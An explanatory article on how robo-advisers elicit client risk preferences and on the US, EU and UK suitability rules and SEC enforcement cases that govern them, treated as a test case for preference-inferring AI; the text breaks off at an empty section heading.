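# Suitability rules for robo-advisers as a test case for AI that infers preferences

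## What a robo-adviser does and what suitability means

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks a client about money and risk, then uses an algorithm to choose an investment portfolio and, usually, to manage it. Most services ask about financial goals, investment horizon, income and other assets, and risk tolerance, according to an *Investor Bulletin* from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment advisers. The first robo-advisers, including Betterment and Wealthfront, started after the 2008 financial crisis. Most robo-advisers put clients' money into exchange-traded funds, which are cheap, trade like shares and usually track a market index. US securities law holds robo-advisers to the same duties as human advisers, including suitability, which means that the advice must fit the client's finances, objectives and risk tolerance. A robo-adviser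 often has no information about the client except the answers to its questionnaire, so the suitability of its advice depends heavily on those answers.

### One client, from answers to portfolio

A parent of a ten-year-old, for example, might want to invest for the child's university costs. Withdrawals would begin in eight years, and the money would run out about four years later.

The broker Charles Schwab publishes a scored quiz, the *Investor profile questionnaire*, for clients like this one. Schwab's robo-adviser uses a different form, but this general quiz works in the same way and its arithmetic is public. The points below come from Sustainable Research and Analysis's *Risk Tolerance Investor Questionnaire* (2025), which adapts Schwab's quiz.

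Two questions concern time. The parent plans to begin withdrawals in six to ten years (7 points) and spend the money over two to five years (1), which gives a horizon score of 8. Five more questions concern risk. The parent says they have a good knowledge of investments (4), wants average risk for average returns (4), has owned bond funds but never stocks (3), and would do nothing if a stock investment lost a quarter of its value (5). The parent also picks the middle of five hypothetical programs, with an average return of 9.2% a year and a worst case of minus 20.9% (6). The risk score is therefore 22 out of 40. A grid combines the two scores, and a horizon score of 7 to 9 with a risk score of 22 gives a "moderate" risk profile, the third of five.

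The individual answers have no further effect. Suppose a second parent gives the same answers, except that this one has owned international funds (8 points instead of 3) and would sell everything after the 25% fall (0 instead of 5). The total is again 22 and the profile is again moderate. The five points gained for having owned international funds offset the five lost for saying they would sell in a crash, which is the behaviour an adviser would most want to know about.

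The robo-adviser then recommends a model portfolio. Schwab's *Guide to Risk Profiles* lists the percentage of stocks that its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, assigned to each of six profiles in April 2025. The "moderate" profile had 42% to 50% in stocks and the rest in bonds, cash and similar holdings. The client can accept the recommendation or, with many services, override it by choosing a different portfolio.

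After that the software mostly runs by itself. Say the parent starts with half the money in stocks. If stocks rise by 22% while the other holdings keep their value, stocks will make up 55% of the account, and the portfolio will be riskier than the one the parent agreed to. According to Morningstar (2025), an investment research firm that reviewed 16 US services, most robo-advisers use automatic rebalancing, which means they trade back to the original mix when a major asset class drifts by a set amount, such as 5 percentage points. A few minutes of answers can therefore determine trades for years. At Wealthfront, for example, the target mix stays the same unless the client changes something or the firm revises its portfolios.

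Sign-up questionnaires differ a good deal. In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, looked at a number of services for its *Report on Digital Investment Advice*. The law firm Morgan Lewis reprints the report in full in its collection of official texts, *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The services asked between four and twelve questions, and most firms sorted clients into five to eight profiles. One service asked only for the client's age and retirement status, income, investing experience and first goal. Another asked whether the client had ever lost 20% or more in a year and, if so, what the client did about it. That question at least concerns a past event, while the Schwab quiz relies on a guess about a future crash.

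### Willingness and capacity

The parent's two scores correspond roughly to risk willingness, which is how much risk a person wants to take, and risk capacity, which is how much loss the person's finances and time horizon can absorb. FINRA treats risk tolerance as covering both and requires brokers to consider both.

FINRA gives the example of two 25-year-olds, one saving for retirement and the other investing to pay for graduate school in three years. They may be equally willing to take risks, but the first has more capacity to do so, with four decades to recover from a crash, while the second may have to sell at a loss after one to pay tuition. FINRA judges willingness by the client's attitude. A client who would accept a possible 20% loss over one year for a higher potential gain is more willing than one who mainly wants to protect the original sum. Problems can arise when willingness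 exceeds capacity, as it would if the person saving for graduate school were comfortable with large risks.

Capacity and willingness call for different kinds of evidence. A service can work out a client's capacity if it asks for facts such as income, savings and when the client needs the money. Willingness is a state of mind, and the client may never have been in a situation that revealed it.

Services differ in which they measure. Morningstar found that Betterment's questionnaire emphasises capacity, while E-Trade's short form leaves it out. (Morningstar uses "risk tolerance" to mean willingness alone.) Services that measure both have to combine them, and the choice of rule matters. The version of Schwab's robo-adviser that it supplies to independent advisers scores capacity and willingness out of 100 each, using five questions for each, and weights them equally. A client with a capacity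 of 80 and a willingness of 40 therefore gets the same score, 60, as a client with a capacity of 40 and a willingness of 80, although the first is merely cautious and the second is FINRA's problem case.

Wealthfront's (2024) white paper on its Classic portfolios describes a rule that instead gives more weight to whichever component is more risk-averse, so both of those clients would score below 60. The firm reasons that people consistently overstate their tolerance for risk, and that a client whose portfolio is too volatile is more likely to sell when the market falls. The rule also penalizes inconsistency, so someone who accepts a lot of risk in one answer and very little in another scores below the weighted average of the answers. Assuming caution when there is doubt about a client seems defensible, though an inconsistent answer may only show that the client misread a question.

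The Schwab quiz uses a blunter rule for short horizons. A client who will start withdrawing within three years and finish within another two scores 1 for horizon. The quiz then ends before any question about risk, and the suggested portfolio is short-term bonds and cash, however willing the client is to hold stocks.

### The formula that the questionnaire replaces

Finance theory has a direct route from a preference to a portfolio. It describes the investor's attitude with one number, the risk-aversion coefficient, written γ (gamma). The model investor likes a high expected return and dislikes variance, which is the square of volatility, the usual measure of how widely returns swing from year to year. The investor scores any portfolio as

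expected return − (γ/2) × variance

and picks the portfolio with the highest score. A higher γ means a heavier penalty for the same swings.

Suppose there are only two things to buy, a stock fund and a safe asset. Write m for the stock fund's expected excess return (what it should earn above the safe rate), σ² for its variance, and w for the share of the money in stocks. Compared with holding only the safe asset, the portfolio gains w × m in expected return and suffers a penalty of (γ/2) × w² × σ². Each extra bit of stock adds return at the constant rate m, while the penalty grows at the rate γ × w × σ², which gets steeper as w rises. The best share is the one at which the two rates are equal:

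share in stocks = expected excess return / (γ × variance)

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2020) calls the general form of this the standard single-period Markowitz strategy, after Harry Markowitz, the economist who founded the approach in 1952. The paper's model adds a second term for clients whose γ changes over time.

Stocks with an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18% have a variance of 0.18², or 0.0324. An investor with γ = 2 should hold 0.05 / (2 × 0.0324), or about 77%, in stocks. An investor with γ = 4 should hold half that, about 39%. If the only options were all stocks or none, the first would choose all stocks, because the risk penalty of 3.24 percentage points is smaller than the 5 points of extra return. The second would choose none, because the penalty doubles to 6.48 points.

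The formula depends on the firm's forecast of returns as well as the client's γ. If the firm halves the expected excess return to 2.5%, the γ = 2 investor also ends up with 39% in stocks. A portfolio therefore reflects both the client's taste for risk and somebody's beliefs about the market, which makes it difficult to infer γ from behaviour.

Few clients could state their γ. One risk-assessment tool in FINRA's review came fairly close to measuring it. The user chose a mix of two securities along each of a series of hypothetical budget lines, and the tool pooled the choices. Most services take a simpler approach, using a scored questionnaire and a limited set of portfolios in place of γ.

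Wealthfront is an example of this substitution, because its optimiser doesn't take γ as an input. For each of twenty levels of volatility, it finds the mix of asset classes with the highest expected return after tax and fees, with no negative holdings, at most 45% in US stocks and at most 35% in most other classes. The questionnaire gives each client a risk score from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5, and each score corresponds to one of the twenty mixes. (There are seven such sets of mixes, to allow for tax rates, California residents and retirement accounts.) But choosing a volatility amounts to choosing a γ. In the two-asset example, the γ = 2 portfolio has a volatility of 13.9% and the γ = 4 portfolio 6.9%, so a firm that assigns a client to the second implicitly treats that client as having γ = 4.

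The same formula gives a rough γ for each Schwab Intelligent Portfolios profile. The estimates in the last column use the share of each portfolio held in stocks and the 5% and 18% from above. They leave out the risk in the bonds and other holdings.

| Risk profile | Share in stocks (Schwab) | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20% | 7.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 29–37% | 5.3–4.2 |
| Moderate | 42–50% | 3.7–3.1 |
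| Moderate growth | 58–66% | 2.7–2.3 |
| Growth | 72–81% | 2.1–1.9 |
| Aggressive growth | 88–94% | 1.8–1.6 |

An error in a client's γ matters much more at the bold end of the scale, where half a point moves the client across a full profile, than at the cautious end, where a whole point would have little effect on the portfolio. A questionnaire would therefore need to be most precise about the clients who say they mind risk least.

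### Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty

People often use these three terms interchangeably, but they ask different things of an adviser.

The SEC's staff wrote in February 2017 guidance, reprinted by Morgan Lewis, that an adviser must reasonably determine that its advice is suitable for the client, given the client's financial situation and investment objectives. An all-stock portfolio for the graduate student would fail that test.

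A best-interest standard also forbids the adviser from putting its own interest ahead of the client's. Suppose two funds would suit the student equally well, but the more expensive one pays the adviser a commission. Either fund would pass a suitability test, but an adviser who picks the more expensive one for the commission breaches the best-interest standard.

Fiduciary duty, the broadest of the three, is a legal duty of care and loyalty to the client. The SEC's staff say it includes obligations to act in the client's best interests, give only suitable advice, and disclose all material facts fully and fairly. Robo-advisers typically register as investment advisers, so they owe this duty even though their advice is automated.

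### The size of the market, and why it makes a test case

Morningstar estimated that US robo-advisers, which rely on client questionnaires, managed between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024, around 2% of a retail market of $36.8 trillion. That total does not appear to be growing. Capponi and colleagues gave a figure of about $750 billion for 2019, and ThinkAdvisor's *18 Top Robo-Advisors Ranked From Worst to Best* (2023) reported a Morningstar estimate of some $740 billion for early 2022. The comparison is loose because counting methods vary, but it shows no sign of the takeover of financial advice that enthusiasts once predicted. The median robo-adviser fee is 0.25% of assets a year, against the 1% that Morningstar gives for traditional advisers. Morningstar found only one remaining service that offered no human advice, so some of the industry's recent record reflects human advice as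 well as software.

Robo-advisers are a useful test case for artificial intelligence because they estimate what a person wants from a small amount of evidence, then invest that person's savings based on the estimate, often without asking again before each trade. The firm behind the software is also legally responsible if the advice is unsuitable. Software that ranks films or chooses advertisements infers preferences too, but a bad guess there rarely breaches a duty of care. Robo-advisers have worked under such a duty for more than a decade, so regulators, economists and psychologists have had time to examine the results.

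It is also a fairly easy case, because the software only has to infer something close to a single number, on a subject for which theory supplies an exact formula, and clients have every reason to answer honestly. Even so, officials doubted from early on that software could do it. In a 2016 report, FINRA asked "How well can software know a client?" but did not answer. That same year, Massachusetts's securities regulator said, in a statement that Morgan Lewis also reprints, that fully automated robo-advisers as then designed might be inherently unable to meet a fiduciary's obligations.

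## What regulators require when software questions a client

Despite those doubts, US regulators never wrote a separate standard of conduct for robo-advisers. A firm's duties depend mainly on whether it acts as an investment adviser, which advises clients or manages their money for a fee, or as a broker, which carries out trades and may recommend some of them.

### The rules in the United States

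Most robo-advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Section 206 of the act bans fraud against clients, and the Supreme Court has long read that ban as creating a fiduciary standard. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the main official account of the standard. The interpretation took effect in July 2019 and applies to all investment advisers, according to Vedder Price's *The New Standards for Investor Protection* (2019).

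An adviser owes clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and the duty of care is the one that concerns questionnaires. It requires the adviser to reasonably understand the client's objectives, which for an ordinary saver means asking about finances, investing experience, financial sophistication and goals. The adviser must also keep this information current, because a client who retires or divorces may need a different portfolio. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly.

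Since 30 June 2020, brokers have had to follow a different standard, Regulation Best Interest. A broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary saver must reasonably believe that it is in that customer's best interest, and must not put the firm's interest first. Unlike an adviser who manages a portfolio, the broker has no general duty to monitor the account afterwards. Two FINRA rules cover what Regulation Best Interest does not.

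| Rule | Where it applies now | What the firm must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act fiduciary duty | Investment advisers, including most robo-advisers | Enough to understand the client's objectives |
| Regulation Best Interest | Brokers' recommendations to people investing for personal or household purposes | The customer's investment profile |
| FINRA Rule 2111 (Suitability) | Brokers' recommendations outside Regulation Best Interest, such as those to institutions | The customer's investment profile |
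| FINRA Rule 2090 (Know Your Customer) | All brokerage accounts | The essential facts about the customer |

An investment profile has nine named factors: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer may need cash) and risk tolerance. The broker must also consider anything else the customer discloses. Some of the services in FINRA's review asked only four questions, which can hardly cover all nine factors. FINRA allows a firm to leave out a factor only if the firm has a reasonable basis to believe the factor is unnecessary.

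When FINRA published its report in 2016, Rule 2111 covered recommendations to ordinary savers. Regulation Best Interest now governs those recommendations but uses the same list of factors, so FINRA's advice on how to question people is still useful, although the report's legal citations are dated.

### Guidance on the questions

The rules contain little detail on how to question a client. The most detailed US advice on this is in FINRA's report and the SEC staff's 2017 guidance, neither of which is binding. FINRA said it was sharing effective practices and reminding firms of existing obligations. The SEC's staff present most of their suggestions as things a firm "may wish to consider", and the commissioners neither approved nor disapproved the document. A firm can ignore a suggestion without breaking a rule, but may then find it harder to show that its advice to clients had a reasonable basis.

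The SEC's staff first consider whether a service's questions produce enough information to support its advice, at sign-up and later. They had seen services recommend portfolios based only on age, income and financial goals. Suppose two 40-year-olds have the same salary and the same retirement goal, but one owes $20,000 on a credit card at 22% interest, which costs $4,400 a year. Paying off the debt would be a better use of $20,000 than almost any portfolio, but a service that asks only about age, income and goals would give both clients the same advice.

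FINRA treats whether a client should invest at all as a question to settle first. One firm in its review, whose clients had between $5,000 and $100,000 to invest, asked about monthly income after expenses to help answer it. Another only urged customers, in its list of frequently asked questions, to keep six months' expenses in savings.

To make questions clearer, the staff suggest explanations or examples that appear when a client hovers over a term. They also note that some forms give the client no room to explain an answer. In a 2015 alert, which Morgan Lewis also reprints, the SEC and FINRA had warned investors that a tool's questions might be ambiguous or "designed to fit you into the tool's predetermined options". For example, most menus have no option for a client who wants to retire at 60 but may need half the money earlier for a parent's care.

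Both bodies also want clients to know how the service uses their answers. The SEC's staff suggest that a firm disclose when the questionnaire may be the only basis for its advice, and explain how and when clients should update their answers. The firm should not imply that it considers a client's other accounts if it doesn't. FINRA recommends that firms contact customers periodically to see whether their circumstances have changed, and establish that a customer wants automatic rebalancing before the software starts it.

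In a redacted information request from September 2017, SEC examiners asked a robo-adviser for the formula behind each client's risk rating, its procedures for handling outdated information and a list of the questions it used to assess suitability. If the firm used only some of its questions for this, it also had to list the rest. The lists would show whether the firm asked many questions but ignored most of the answers.

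### When answers contradict each other

The SEC's staff give the example of a client who asks for a conservative strategy but wants to invest mainly in high-yield bonds, which are risky. They suggest that the questionnaire alert the client to the conflict, or that the system flag it for the firm to follow up. FINRA ranks the possible responses. The firm should try to resolve the contradiction by talking to the customer or, in a purely digital service, by pointing it out and asking more questions. If it doesn't, using the more cautious answer is better than averaging the answers, which FINRA calls "a poor practice".

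Suppose a client with $100,000 says in one answer that losing more than 10% in a year is unacceptable, which suggests a portfolio with 20% in stocks. In another, the client wants the highest possible growth and is happy to accept large falls, which suggests 80%. Averaging the two allocations gives 50%. If stocks then fall by 40% and everything else holds its value, the client loses $20,000, twice the stated limit. The cautious portfolio would have lost $8,000.

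Averaging makes sense when two answers are slightly different readings of the same attitude, because the errors partly cancel. But answers this far apart suggest that the client misread a question or was thinking of different money in each case. The right share is then probably close to either 20% or 80%, rather than 50%, and one more question could show which.

The mean-variance formula gives a rough estimate of how far the portfolio's score falls short of the client's ideal under each response if the firm doesn't ask. The table shows this shortfall in percentage points of return a year. It assumes, as before, that stocks have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, and that each answer is equally likely to be the true one.

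| Response | Share in stocks | Cost if the cautious answer is true | Cost if the bold answer is true | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the cautious answer | 20% | 0 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Average the two | 50% | 1.13 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Use the bold answer | 80% | 4.50 | 0 | 2.25 |

Caution does better here because a client who dislikes risk suffers more from an error of a given size. But in this model, caution beats averaging only when the bold answer implies more than three times as much in stocks as the cautious one. If the answers implied 40% and 80%, averaging would lose slightly less than caution, 0.19 points against 0.25. FINRA's blanket objection to averaging therefore needs the further premise that a loss the client cannot accept is worse than a gain the client misses, which is a reasonable view for a regulator whose job is to protect investors.

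FINRA acknowledges that the cautious answer may also fail to reflect the risk the client wants. If the bold answer was accurate, the client in the example gives up 3 percentage points of expected return a year, or $3,000 in the first year. This client may never complain, because account statements don't show what a different portfolio would have returned.

FINRA's objection also applies to more of the industry than it might seem, because adding up points is a form of averaging. A quiz that only totals points, as Schwab's does, can't detect conflicting answers, so the software can't ask the client about them.

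### When the client overrides the recommendation

Some robo-advisers let a client override the recommendation by moving a slider or changing a risk score. The SEC's staff accept overrides but see a danger in them, because some services give clients no chance to discuss the change with a person. The staff say a firm should consider explaining, perhaps in a pop-up box, why it believes other portfolios may better suit the client's objective and risk profile, but they do not ask it to block the change.

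An override is hard to interpret. A client who moves from 45% in stocks to 90% may be correcting a bad estimate, since a short questionnaire doesn't cover everything the client knows. Or the client may have just read about a rising market. A warning box doesn't distinguish between these cases, but asking the client the reason for the change might. FINRA similarly suggests that when customers frequently change their profiles online, the broker should contact them to find out why.

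Which part of the risk profile the client is disputing also matters. Clients have some authority on their own willingness to take risks, so an override may be better evidence of it than a quiz score. But moving a slider doesn't change a client's risk capacity. A student whose tuition is due in three years still needs the money then, however far the slider goes. The staff's guidance doesn't distinguish disputes about willingness from disputes about capacity, so a firm that follows it could show the same pop-up in either case.

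### Can software be a fiduciary?

The Massachusetts Securities Division set out its case against fully automated advice in April 2016. A fiduciary must investigate the client's situation and give personal advice based on it, and the Division argued that robo-advisers, as then designed, did too little of either. They typically did not ask about assets held elsewhere, and they often left clients to report changes in their own lives. They did not verify the answers. The Division also worried that a firm might have no independent way to tell whether a client was a child or had diminished mental capacity.

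The Division objected even more strongly to the contracts. One popular robo-adviser's agreement made the client responsible for determining that the investments were in the client's best interests. Many agreements required clients to indemnify the firm for account losses. The Division said that such disclaimers turned the fiduciary relationship "on its head", and that state-registered advisers could not use them to cure a failure to meet their duties.

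The statement was narrower than its language suggests. It covered only advisers registered with the state, and most of the popular robo-advisers were registered with the SEC. The Division promised to judge applicants case by case, and conceded in a footnote that nothing in the law prevents an internet-based adviser from complying and that human contact does not guarantee compliance. Although the statement used the word "inherently", the Division's argument was mostly about how firms had built their services.

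Morgan Lewis defended the industry in a white paper that October, arguing mainly that no single standard of care applies to every adviser. The law judges care and skill in relation to the service the client agreed to buy, and human advisers often limit their services. One may write a financial plan and disclaim any duty to update it, while another may manage part of a client's wealth and take no responsibility for the rest. If those advisers can be fiduciaries, so can a robo-adviser that manages one account for one goal. The firm also cited a survey in which only 8% of advisers accepted clients with less than $100,000, so without robo-advisers many people would realistically have no adviser.

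The argument about scope is persuasive, but only if clients understand how narrow the service is. Someone who hands over their retirement savings might well assume that the firm has considered their debts. The argument also doesn't justify the worst contracts. Agreeing to manage only one account limits the firm's job, but these contracts make clients decide whether the advice is suitable, which is what they are paying the firm to do.

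The SEC took a position between the two. Its staff wrote in 2017 that robo-advisers have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers and may meet them in various ways. The staff therefore did not share the view that automation might disqualify an adviser, but they did share several of the Division's worries, including questionnaires that ask too little and misleading impressions of what a service covers. In 2019 the SEC said that an agreement can shape the relationship but cannot waive the fiduciary duty altogether, for example by stating that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary.

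Another rule gives firms a reason to keep human staff. A service that puts thousands of clients into identical portfolios can look like a mutual fund, which would have to register as an investment company. Rule 3a-4 offers a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a firm can be sure of avoiding that status. The firm must obtain information about each client's finances and objectives, and must make knowledgeable staff reasonably available for consultation (Anderson, Burns and colleagues, 2017, *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers*). A firm without such staff can still operate outside the safe harbour, but it can't be sure of avoiding investment company status.

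### The European Union

In the EU, the investment firm is responsible for assessing suitability, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. This rule is set out in a delegated regulation (detailed rules that the European Commission adopts) under the main statute, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). A contract like the one Massachusetts described, in which the client judges whether the investments are suitable, would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

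Article 25 of the directive requires a firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio to learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and investment objectives. The directive lists the ability to bear losses, which is part of the financial situation, separately from risk tolerance, which is part of the objectives. If the firm cannot get the information it needs, it must not make a recommendation.

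The delegated regulation also requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that clients are likely to understand the questionnaire, that risk-profiling tools are fit for purpose and that clients' answers are consistent. The EU therefore requires much of what the SEC's staff only suggest, though firms have a lot of discretion over what counts as "reasonable steps".

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, also issues guidelines on suitability. In the current version, which has applied since October 2023, it warns firms against relying on clients' self-assessments. A firm could ask which products clients have traded, how often and how recently, instead of whether they feel experienced enough for a product. It could also ask how large a loss they would accept over a given period, rather than whether they are comfortable with risk. The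 Schwab quiz, a US product, gives clients points for saying they have a good knowledge of investments, which is the kind of answer ESMA wants firms to check against facts. But clients answering the question about losses still have to guess how they would feel, so the guidelines improve the evidence on experience more than the evidence on willingness to take risk.

Since 2022, EU firms have also had to ask clients about sustainability preferences, such as whether they want a minimum share of the portfolio in environmentally sustainable investments. If no product matches, the client may adapt the preference, and the firm must record the decision and the client's reasons. This is stricter than the US guidance on overrides, where a pop-up that doesn't ask for reasons might be enough.

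A reform called the Retail Investment Strategy would have shortened some of these questionnaires. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to let advisers skip the check on knowledge and experience when recommending diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Political Agreement on the EU Retail Investment Strategy*. Many of the index fund portfolios that robo-advisers recommend would probably have qualified. In *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, Linklaters expected most of the changes to apply only from about the second quarter of 2029, even on the original timetable.

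On 12 November 2026 the Parliament rejected the directive that contained this change but adopted a companion regulation on the information sheets that accompany investment products. Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from the political group of the Parliament's lead negotiator, put the margin of the rejection at 15 votes. Most people had regarded approval as a formality. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reported that members thought the new rules involved too much bureaucracy and too little protection. Mulder (2026), in the public-affairs newsletter *EU Friday*, blamed lobbying by asset managers who objected to having to prove that their funds gave value for money. Neither account suggests that suitability questions decided the vote.

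The file is now with the Council, which represents the member states, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The existing suitability rules, including the check on knowledge and experience, stay in place for now. ESMA may still revise its guidelines. The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog targets retail investor barriers, from complex rules to hidden fees* (2026) reported that respondents to an ESMA inquiry thought suitability assessments protected investors but could be burdensome for simple products and digital sales. ESMA had planned to align any changes with the final reform, whose outcome is now uncertain.

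### The United Kingdom

The UK kept most of the MiFID II suitability rules after leaving the EU, and they are now in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A robo-adviser that recommends a portfolio to an individual must still ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives, including risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses. The firm remains responsible for the assessment when software carries it out.

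Since April 2026, firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer a service called targeted support, which does not require a full assessment of each person. The firm defines a group of people with common characteristics and prepares a suggestion that suits the group. It then checks whether a customer belongs to the group and, if so, makes the suggestion. For example, the group might be bank customers who have no expensive debts and hold far more cash than they need for emergencies, and the suggestion might be to invest some of that cash in a diversified fund. The FCA designed the regime for the many people who don't pay for individual advice and get little help without it.

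This avoids much of the difficulty of eliciting preferences but ignores differences within the group. Under the mean-variance formula, a person whose alternative is cash gains from any share in stocks that is less than twice their own ideal. In a group whose ideal shares run from 20% to 80%, a fund with 50% in stocks would leave the most cautious members worse off than cash would. A fund with 35% would benefit everyone, though the boldest would still hold less than half the stocks they want. The firm therefore needs a good idea of how cautious the most cautious members are, but it doesn't need to know each customer's ideal share.

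## What examinations and enforcement cases found

The SEC uses examinations and enforcement cases to check whether US robo-advisers meet these duties. Its examiners inspect firms' records, usually in confidence. If they find problems, they send the firm a deficiency letter to request corrections, but they impose no penalty. Its enforcement lawyers bring public cases, which can end in large payments. Examiners criticised some robo-advisers' questionnaires, but in the seven enforcement cases described below, the SEC never accused a firm of misjudging how much risk its clients wanted or could afford.

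### What examiners asked for

The September 2017 information request, which Morgan Lewis reprints, was part of a series of examinations called the Electronic Investment Advice Initiative. The firm had to provide the formula for each client's risk rating and list the data fields it used to flag answers that conflicted with each other or with the chosen portfolio, such as a low risk tolerance combined with an aggressive strategy. It also had to say whether the software alerted the client to these conflicts or prompted staff to step in.

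Other items concerned how the firm matched risk profiles to portfolios. Examiners asked for any research supporting the firm's view of which clients each portfolio suited, and for any reports that tracked how far accounts had drifted from the asset mix expected for their risk score. They also asked for a list of every robo-advised account, with the client's date of birth, income, net worth and risk level.

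With these records, an examiner could recalculate a client's score and check that the portfolio matched it. An 85-year-old with a small income and an aggressive profile would stand out. But a score can be calculated correctly from a poor questionnaire. None of the items on risk profiling covered whether clients who took the questionnaire twice got the same score, which would test its reliability, or whether high scorers stayed calm when markets fell, which would bear on its validity.

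The SEC requested data that would have allowed a rough check on whether the questionnaires measured risk tolerance accurately. Firms had to give the opening date, closing date and risk level of every account that closed during the examination period. If clients with aggressive profiles had left in unusually large numbers after a market fall, the questionnaire had probably overestimated their risk tolerance. The SEC staff's published findings did not include this comparison.

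### What examiners found

The SEC published those findings in a November 2021 risk alert, *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Nearly all the firms examined had received a deficiency letter, according to the law firm Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021).

The problems may have been less serious than this suggests, because a firm could get a letter for failing to send out privacy notices as well as for a bad questionnaire. The staff also picked a varied group of firms, not a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry. The alert doesn't estimate how many clients had unsuitable portfolios.

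The staff found that some firms based their advice on only a few data points from questionnaires. They thought this raised the risk that the advice would not be in the client's best interest. A firm that did this could also lose the safe harbour of Rule 3a-4, which requires firms to treat clients individually. Some firms did not periodically ask clients whether their circumstances had changed.

Some firms also made it hard for clients to say what they wanted. Rule 3a-4 entitles clients to impose reasonable restrictions on their accounts. An oil company employee, for example, might want no oil shares, because they could lose both their job and their savings in an oil slump. Some firms prohibited restrictions, while others made the client switch to a different model portfolio or warned of negative consequences without explaining them. Some firms required a minimum balance before clients could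 discuss such things with a knowledgeable person, and some offered only technical support.

Many firms did not test whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some had no procedures for checking that the algorithm worked as intended or that rebalancing happened as disclosed. Firms that licensed their software had no procedures for assessing how the provider handled these matters. The staff worried about coding errors, trading errors and code that could not handle unusual markets.

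Testing matters more for software than for a human adviser because software repeats its mistakes. If the table that converts scores into portfolios has a wrong entry, every client with that score gets the wrong portfolio, and none of them looks like an exception because they all get the same treatment.

The staff considered most of the firms' compliance programmes inadequate, and some firms had no written policies on important matters. More than half had contract terms that limited their liability in ways that might be inconsistent with fiduciary duty. Massachusetts had complained about such terms five years earlier.

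The better firms tested their algorithms at least quarterly and involved people other than the developers, such as portfolio managers or compliance staff. Most firms restricted who could change the code. Examiners cited no portfolio management deficiencies at firms with effective compliance programmes. This suggests that the problems were avoidable, although those firms may simply have been better run overall.

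Dechert objected that regulators count the main strengths of automated advice, such as consistency and scale, as failures to treat clients individually. The objection has some merit, because two clients who are alike in every relevant way should get the same portfolio, and software is better than people at ensuring that. But a service that asks four questions can't tell whether two clients are that similar, so the objection doesn't help firms with very short questionnaires.

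### The enforcement cases

All seven firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. No court tested the facts, and both sides had reasons to agree on an account of them that each could accept. The cases show which conduct the SEC chose to pursue and could get a firm to settle over, but not how common that conduct was.

Most of the charges rest on two parts of the Advisers Act. Section 206(2) bans practices that operate as a fraud or deceit on clients, though the SEC only has to show negligence. Section 206(4) is the basis for more specific rules, including one on advertising and one that requires written compliance policies.

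| Firm | Year | Main fault | Charges | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | 2018 | Misdescribed the service | Antifraud, advertising, compliance and others | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable | 2018 | Misdescribed its results | Antifraud, advertising, compliance, records | $80,000 |
| SoFi Wealth | 2021 | Acted on another interest | Antifraud, compliance | $300,000 |
| Wahed Invest | 2022 | Both | Antifraud, advertising, compliance | $300,000 |
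| Schwab (three subsidiaries) | 2022 | Acted on another interest, and misdescribed it | Antifraud, advertising, compliance | $187 million |
| Betterment | 2023 | Misdescribed the service | Antifraud, compliance, records | $9 million |
| Ally Invest | 2026 | Acted on another interest, and misdescribed it | Antifraud | $500,000 |

The payments come to about $197 million, and Schwab paid 95% of that, so the totals reflect the Schwab case more than which kind of fault the SEC takes most seriously.

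### Services that did not work as described

Wealthfront and Hedgeable were the first robo-advisers the SEC penalised. The Wealthfront case concerned tax-loss harvesting, or selling an investment that has fallen in value so that the loss reduces the client's tax bill. The benefit shrinks if the same investment is bought in any of the client's accounts within 30 days before or after the sale, making it a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor all their accounts for trades that might cause wash sales, but it did not. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of enrolled accounts, according to the SEC (2018). The firm had also retweeted clients' testimonials, which the rules then prohibited, and paid bloggers for referrals without the required disclosure.

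Hedgeable, a much smaller firm with about $81 million under management, published comparisons of its clients' returns with those of two competitors. The comparisons included less than 4% of its client accounts, which had done better than average. The competitors' figures were not based on their actual trading models.

Betterment's case also concerned tax-loss harvesting. The firm told clients it scanned their accounts daily for losses to harvest, but it later scanned them less often, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023). It did not disclose this change or a programming constraint that affected some clients. Two coding errors stopped the software from harvesting losses for others. The SEC (2023) found that these problems affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The firm had also changed its client contracts without advance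 notice. Its $9 million penalty went into a fund for the affected clients.

The loss averaged roughly $160 per account, and few clients could have noticed it, because an account statement lists the trades the software made, not the ones it should have made. The investigation began with an SEC examination, so finding the fault took someone with access to the firm's records.

These three firms failed in carrying out what clients had asked for and in describing how the software did it, not in understanding what clients wanted. Wealthfront and Betterment both knew that people who enrolled in tax-loss harvesting wanted lower tax bills.

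### Portfolios that served the firm

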